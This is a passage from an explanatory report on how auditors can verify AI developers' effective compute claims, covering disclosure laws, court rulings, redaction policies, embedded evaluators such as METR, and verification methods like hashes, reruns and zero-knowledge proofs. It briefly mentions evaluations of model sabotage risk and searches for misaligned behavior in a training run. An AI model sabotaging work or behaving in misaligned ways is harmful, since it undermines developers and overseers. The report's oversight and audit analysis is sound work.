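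| California AB 2013 | High-level summary of training data | No separate access | A general description of training data only |
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | Technical documentation, with more on request | A description of each covered model's recipe and data; scaling runs only through a specific request |

### How courts have treated compelled disclosure

The leading American case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. To sell pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its research on their safety. The law let the agency publish some of this research and use it when considering competitors' applications. Monsanto argued that the government was taking its property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

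The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, but its decision depended on when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as a trade secret. Monsanto reasonably relied on that guarantee, so disclosing this data could amount to a taking and require compensation. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after the law changed in 1978, because it knew how the agency might use the data and submitted it anyway in return for permission to sell its products.

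A legislature that wants access to scaling runs would therefore do well to set the rules before developers hand anything over. SB 53 and the Illinois law now let developers withhold trade secrets. If a later law forced developers to publish information they had supplied under those terms, they could argue, as Monsanto did, that they had relied on a promise. Hattingh also warns that, across the industry, transparency rules become harder to change once companies have built their strategies around them.

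xAI's case against AB 2013 tests how far a state can go in requiring public disclosure. The law lists 12 topics, including the sources of the datasets, their approximate size and whether the developer cleaned them. Unlike SB 53, it has no exception for trade secrets. xAI sued in December 2025 and published a limited summary the next day, which it described as revealing no trade secrets.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but according to PPC Land, he found xAI's claims too abstract because the company hadn't alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would succeed in arguing that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, but this was not enough for an injunction.

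The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on November 18. The judges seemed skeptical of xAI, according to Atkins (2026) in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision by November 28, and developers still had to comply with the law.

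Judge Bernal's order shows that a company claiming a trade secret in court has to identify it precisely enough to separate it from what the industry already knows. SB 53, by contrast, lets the company redact first and explain only as much as secrecy allows. Outsiders might learn more if regulators asked developers to justify redactions, at least in private, to the standard that courts apply.

xAI's trouble in court doesn't mean that a state could require developers to publish full recipes. AB 2013 asks only for high-level summaries. Hattingh gives the example of a company that has invented a better way to filter data. It could state that it filters its data without revealing how. If a law demanded the filter itself, the company could point to a specific secret, and its takings claim would be much stronger.

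Another recent Ninth Circuit decision may matter for effective compute. On November 9, the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but blocked a requirement to report emissions from their suppliers and customers. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California’s Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that the blocked requirement concerned the conduct of independent third parties, and that companies may have to rely on outside estimates to report it.

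By analogy, a state would have a better chance of requiring a developer to report its own raw compute or measured losses than its estimate of a rival's effective compute. A developer's estimate of its own model's effective compute falls somewhere between, because it concerns the developer's own product but depends on a training run that nobody carried out. The courts in these cases did not have to decide how to treat such an estimate.

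### Redactions in Anthropic's policy

Companies also write redaction rules for documents they publish voluntarily. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to minimize redactions in its public Risk Reports. It may redact for legal, public safety or privacy reasons, and to protect intellectual property, including technical details of its models and training methods, trade secrets and other confidential business information. These reasons cover practically everything in an effective compute calculation, and the company says the list is not exhaustive.

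Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and says it will "aim to" give a brief justification, which it warns will often be very general. SB 53 is firmer and requires a justification as far as the reason for secrecy permits. Anthropic's policy also has no equivalent to SB 53's five-year rule. That rule would apply to a Risk Report only if Anthropic published the report to comply with the law, and the company says it will use separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its policy.

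Anthropic calls a report "significantly redacted" if someone with only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions. If such a report also covers a model that crosses the automated AI R&D threshold, at least one external reviewer must examine a nearly complete version and comment on whether the redactions were reasonable. The reviewer may not reveal details such as the model's architecture, cost or size.

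Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its leaders decide whether a report is significantly redacted. The company's two statements of November 2026, one about itself and one about its newest model, do not make clear whether the review is now mandatory. At least 200 employees see the full report and could object if they thought the public version omits too much.

Even an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report may not contain what an auditor would need. The policy requires evidence about capabilities and an analysis of the risks, but not scaling runs or effective compute figures.

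### What a reader of a redacted report can check

Readers can judge a trade-secret claim partly by what the developer redacts. It is easy to accept that a data mixture is a trade secret. If the developer also withholds the name of a reference model that it may already have released to the public, readers should ask what a competitor could do with the name. Readers can also compare successive reports. If a developer published its error range last year and redacts it this year, the range probably has not become a trade secret in the meantime.

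Outside parties may still be able to check whether the numbers left after redaction are consistent with one another. Suppose a report gives the two losses from the running example, 2.00 and 1.93, and an effective compute multiple of 5.9x, but redacts the constants of the scaling law. For exponents from 0.092 to 0.154, the range that Gundlach and colleagues list, the irreducible loss would have to be between about 1.54 and 1.71 to give that multiple. Those values are plausible, so the figures are consistent, although they could still be wrong.

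Suppose the developer reports the same losses but claims an increase of only 1.2x. With an irreducible loss of 1.5, the exponent would have to be about 0.83, more than four times the steepest value in the refits of the Chinchilla data. A lower irreducible loss would reduce the required exponent, but even an irreducible loss of zero, the lowest possible value, would require an exponent of about 0.195. The reader would have good reason to reject the claim, or at least to ask whether the developer had used a different kind of curve.

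This check requires both losses, measured on the same evaluation set with the same tokenizer, and a multiple stated relative to the reference model. If the developer redacts either loss, the reader can make almost any multiple fit by choosing a value for the missing loss.

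## Arrange access for an auditor

An auditor will do better with a request that lists each record, explains why the auditor needs it, and asks for no more access than the question requires. A developer can easily turn down a request for "everything about effective compute", or answer it with a few slides of results.

### One request, in order

Four kinds of access cover the whole audit. A summary is a written statement from the developer. In on-site reading, the auditor reads the original records on the developer's premises. In a supervised rerun, the auditor chooses the inputs and watches the developer's machines carry out a calculation. With a full copy, the auditor takes the record away.

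| Record | Question it answers | Least access that suffices | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written statement of the claim | Which figure should the auditor reproduce? | Summary | The developer changed the baseline or the measure after seeing the result |
| Evaluation set, weights and method of averaging | Did the developer fix the test in advance? | On-site reading | The files are newer than the first results |
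| Hardware logs and configurations of the reference model and the new model | How much raw compute did each run use? | On-site reading | The hardware and parameter methods disagree by more than utilization can explain |
| List of all runs with the reference recipe | Did the developer leave out inconvenient runs? | On-site reading | Gaps in the run numbers, or exclusions without a reason |
| Compute and losses of the scaling runs | Does the curve follow from the runs? | Full copy, with compute as a fraction of C0 | Curves that fit equally well fall on both sides of the threshold |
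| Fitting code | Can the auditor obtain the same constants? | Supervised rerun | Other starting values give a better fit |
| Saved models from both recipes | What loss does each model have on the same text? | Supervised rerun | The old models don't reach their recorded losses |
| Index of the training data | Had either model seen the test text? | Supervised rerun of the search | Matches for only one of the two models |
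| Tuning logs for both recipes | Did the old recipe get a fair chance? | On-site reading | The old recipe was still improving when its trials stopped |
| Code, data and settings of the reference recipe | Does it reproduce the old runs, and would better tuning improve it? | Supervised rerun | A small rerun misses the old loss, or the gain from tuning grows with size |

The early items cost little to check, and a failure there can end the audit. If the developer can't say which reference model it used, the auditor has no reason to pay for reruns. The table has no row for a run of the old recipe at 5.9 × C0 because no record of one exists.

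The developer needs to give the auditor a full copy of only the scaling run record, which is a short table of numbers. The auditor needs the copy to try many curves with programs it chooses. Dividing every compute figure by C0 hides how much compute the runs used without changing the effective compute multiple. A rival could still learn the slope of the developer's curve from the table, so the auditor would have to keep the table confidential.

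Developers sometimes publish one of these items themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI released the loss of 13 base models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. He wants developers to adopt this measure as a common standard.

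*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after February 2026. Converting a fall in loss into effective compute requires knowing the rest of the loss curve. With an exponent of 0.15, a fall of 0.156 corresponds to a 7.4-fold increase in effective compute if the reducible loss starts at 0.60, and about a 130-fold increase if it starts at 0.30.

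### What reviewers have received so far

METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its models. The public evidence included results from capability tests and an alignment audit, trials with "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately give a bad trait), and observations of models already in use. An auditor of effective compute would also need training records. METR expected its practices at the time to fail if a developer tried to game the review.

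METR studied the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. An auditor with such access could run benchmarks on a model before its release, but couldn't necessarily measure its pretraining loss.

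Reviewers of a risk report may get conclusions without the data behind them. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the survey results gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the wording of the questions. It also found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires it to report the results of its evaluations, but not its scaling runs.

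In an external review under the policy, Anthropic may withhold information from the reviewers only if the law forbids sharing it or if Anthropic must withhold it to protect its legal rights. Anthropic chooses the reviewers and excludes organizations with a financial interest in the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the choice.

Reviewers are not allowed to disclose a model's architecture, cost or size. A reviewer could therefore write that an effective compute figure was too high, but might have to leave out the raw compute figure that showed this.

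Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report. That is enough time to refit a curve, but little time to train new scaling runs. The full set of small reruns in the running example would take about two months on 2,048 chips, so a reviewer starting on the first day would need more than 4,000 chips to finish in 30 days. Anthropic also commissions a roughly annual review of its compliance with the policy, but that review covers procedure, not the substance of Anthropic's conclusions.

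### The closest thing to an efficiency audit

METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace of progress came closest to an audit of training efficiency. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR's list of data, as quoted by thezvi, includes historical figures on algorithmic efficiency, model strength in pretraining and reinforcement learning, compute utilization and data efficiency. METR also received training compute figures for many areas of work and held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic declined to provide a few items it considered too sensitive.

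METR used the compute figures to rule out one explanation for Anthropic's faster progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that the speedup was not due to faster growth in training compute. An outsider could hardly have established this from public estimates.

But Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data, and the summary doesn't say whether METR saw individual scaling runs or only Anthropic's estimates from them. An auditor who receives only the estimates can't check an effective compute claim by testing the choice of runs or refitting the curve.

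METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and had the right to say when its findings depended on redacted material. Its public version includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details could help other developers go faster.

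METR changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information. An auditor who stopped after the first summaries might have published a different conclusion. Auditors therefore have good reason to ask for the underlying records even when a summary seems clear.

The public report refers to unreleased models by codenames such as "Model 2". A developer could also give its reference model a codename. Readers could then see whether the baseline had changed between two reports, without learning which product the codename referred to.

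### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that in early October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

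The companies and evaluators also discussed a rule barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder for one team to measure two developers' models with the same program.

Anthropic announced more definite terms later in October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings about risks, incidents or practices. The METR employees can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

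The ban on architecture information would limit an effective compute audit without preventing it. If Anthropic gave METR the records, METR could still count compute from hardware logs, score saved models and refit a curve. It could not use the parameter method or inspect a complete training recipe. Anthropic could run the old recipe on METR's behalf, but METR would then find it hard to tell whether someone had weakened the recipe.

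Anthropic's first announced evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

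On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that offer access to model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and researchers. Those resources would cover much of the audit request. But OpenAI grants access according to each assessment's needs, and the initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so they don't cover training efficiency. METR, for example, will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI had promised.

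Under its terms, Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. If an engineer told an auditor under similar terms that nobody had tuned the old recipe properly, the auditor would need the tuning logs to publish that without the developer's confirmation.

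Employees may also hesitate to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

The voluntary White House accord of September 29 calls on companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The quoted wording doesn't mention training efficiency, and reports at the time described the funding, access and reporting lines as unsettled. OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of keeping its commitments under the accord.

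### Grades of access and grades of assurance

Several people have tried to define how much access is enough. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. In January 2026, researchers proposed a preliminary set of access levels to match the Code's different standards.

Anthropic has developed its own three access tiers for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may publicly challenge. METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

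A high access tier is little evidence of how thoroughly the evaluator checked a number. Someone with employee-like access could copy 5.9x from an internal document. For effective compute, an auditor should state how it checked each input. A refit from the developer's records shows that 5.9x follows from them. Scoring the saved models and repeating some small runs also tests whether the records are accurate.

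### Reruns on isolated machines

A supervised rerun can protect both parties' secrets. The developer copies the old recipe onto machines with no outside connection. The auditor chooses the model sizes and random starting values, starts the runs, and takes away only the losses and compute counts, so the developer's code and data never leave its premises.

The auditor can bring a fresh evaluation set to the same machines, score the models on it, and then erase it to keep it out of the developer's future training data. Both sides have to agree in advance on what may leave the machines, since a detailed error log could reveal part of the architecture or the evaluation set.

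Isolation doesn't show that the developer loaded the right recipe. A developer could load a worse one to exaggerate its progress. Comparing the new losses with those of the original small runs would expose a crude substitution, provided the original records are genuine.

### Hashes made before training

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character in the file produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a large private file from its hash. If a developer publishes the hashes of its code, data and evaluation set before training, an auditor can later recalculate them on site and check whether the files have changed.

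The auditor can check one piece of the dataset without reading the rest. The program can hash each batch of text, combine the hashes in pairs, and keep combining the results until a single string remains, called a Merkle root. With a million batches, about 20 intermediate hashes are enough to show that a particular batch belongs to the dataset.

For an effective compute claim, the developer should also publish hashes of the evaluation weights, the fitting method and the rule for excluding runs. If the developer hashed only a short record, such as the figure "5.9x", anyone could recover it by hashing every plausible multiple until one matched. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this.

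Hashes are much less useful for old recipes, because a hash published today shows that a file existed today but can't prove that a developer used it three years ago. A developer that expects to use its current recipe as a future baseline should publish a hash of it now.

### Repeating part of a training run

An auditor can also check how a developer produced a finished model. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that developers keep a training transcript, a record of the code, data, settings and saved checkpoints from a run. The auditor chooses a random segment of the run, retrains from its starting checkpoint, and compares the result with its ending checkpoint.

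If a fraction f of the segments is false and the auditor checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is about:

1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose the developer divides a run into 1,000 equal segments and 5 per cent of them are false. Checking 60 segments gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment and uses 6 per cent of the original compute. If only one segment is false, the same check has a 6 per cent chance of finding it.

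Even if the developer is honest, a rerun may not match the original exactly. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On training chips, that order can change between runs. The auditor can accept small differences, which could let small alterations go undetected, or require the developer to use slower methods that always add in the same order.

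### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 paper by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposes using these proofs for the pretraining of large models.

Existing methods are far from that scale. One system took about 250 seconds to prove a single fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model, while a leading training run involves millions of steps on a much larger model. Earlier systems also convert the model's numbers into a form that suits the proof, so they don't check the exact arithmetic the training chips performed.

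Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would check samples of the run instead of proving every step. The developer first publishes one hash that covers the architecture, the data and the model's initial parameters:

H(H(architecture) ∥ Merkle root of data ∥ Merkle root of initial parameters)

Here H is the hash function, and the vertical bars mean joining strings. During training, the developer also publishes hashes of selected intermediate results. A separate device, ideally one the auditor owns, hashes the traffic between the machines. Without this device, the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place.

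The auditor then selects a step to check. The developer repeats that step from saved parameters and gives the results to a program. The program compares samples of the results with the published hashes, checks the arithmetic, and produces a proof that the auditor can verify without seeing the architecture.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until around mid-2029. They expect the developer's training costs to rise by a single-digit percentage. For a $100 million run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, they estimate $1.6 million to $8.2 million for making the calculations exactly repeatable and $0.5 million to $1.5 million for hashing, or about $2 million to $10 million in total. This total excludes the cost of producing the proofs.

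These are projections for a system that nobody has built. The estimate for repeatable calculations comes from a test with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. The proposal lists 13 open problems, and the design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, reinforcement learning, or training across several data centers.

Some of the problems are ordinary engineering problems. Making one common way of dividing a model among chips repeatable currently reduces the communication speed between them by 64 to 89 per cent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that matching training calculations to network traffic is the central open engineering problem. Storage is another problem. One copy of the parameters of a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 810 gigabytes, so saving a copy after each of a million steps would take about 810 petabytes. The developer could save fewer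 copies and recalculate the steps between them, but only if the calculations are exactly repeatable.

### What a proven run leaves open

Suppose these methods worked perfectly and the developer in the running example proved that it had carried out both main runs and all five scaling runs as declared. The auditor could then be sure of the raw compute. If the developer also proved its loss measurements, the auditor could be sure of each model's loss on the chosen text.

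A proof confirms which settings the developer used, not whether better ones exist, so the old recipe could still have a poor learning rate that only tuning trials could reveal. If retuning would make the old recipe 1.4 times as efficient, the developer could prove every run and still report an efficiency multiplier of 2.0 instead of 1.4.

A proof of the declared runs also cannot show that the list is complete. If C0 is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the smallest scaling run takes about 4,300 chip-hours, or less than three minutes on a cluster of 100,000 chips. A developer could repeat that run several times and declare only the loss that suits its claim. An auditor could compare the declared runs with the cluster's total chip-hours, but one missing run would account for only 0.006 per cent of a month's capacity. Monitoring every job on the cluster would make runs harder to omit, but would also expose much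 more of the developer's research.

Hashes can show that the developer chose its evaluation set before training, but not that the set is a good one. In the earlier example with separate gains on code and general text, whether the model passed 4x could depend on the weight given to code. The developer could commit to a convenient weight in advance and prove the result. The auditor would have to judge which weight fits the purpose of the threshold, and readers could assess that judgment only if the terms of access allowed the auditor to describe the test.
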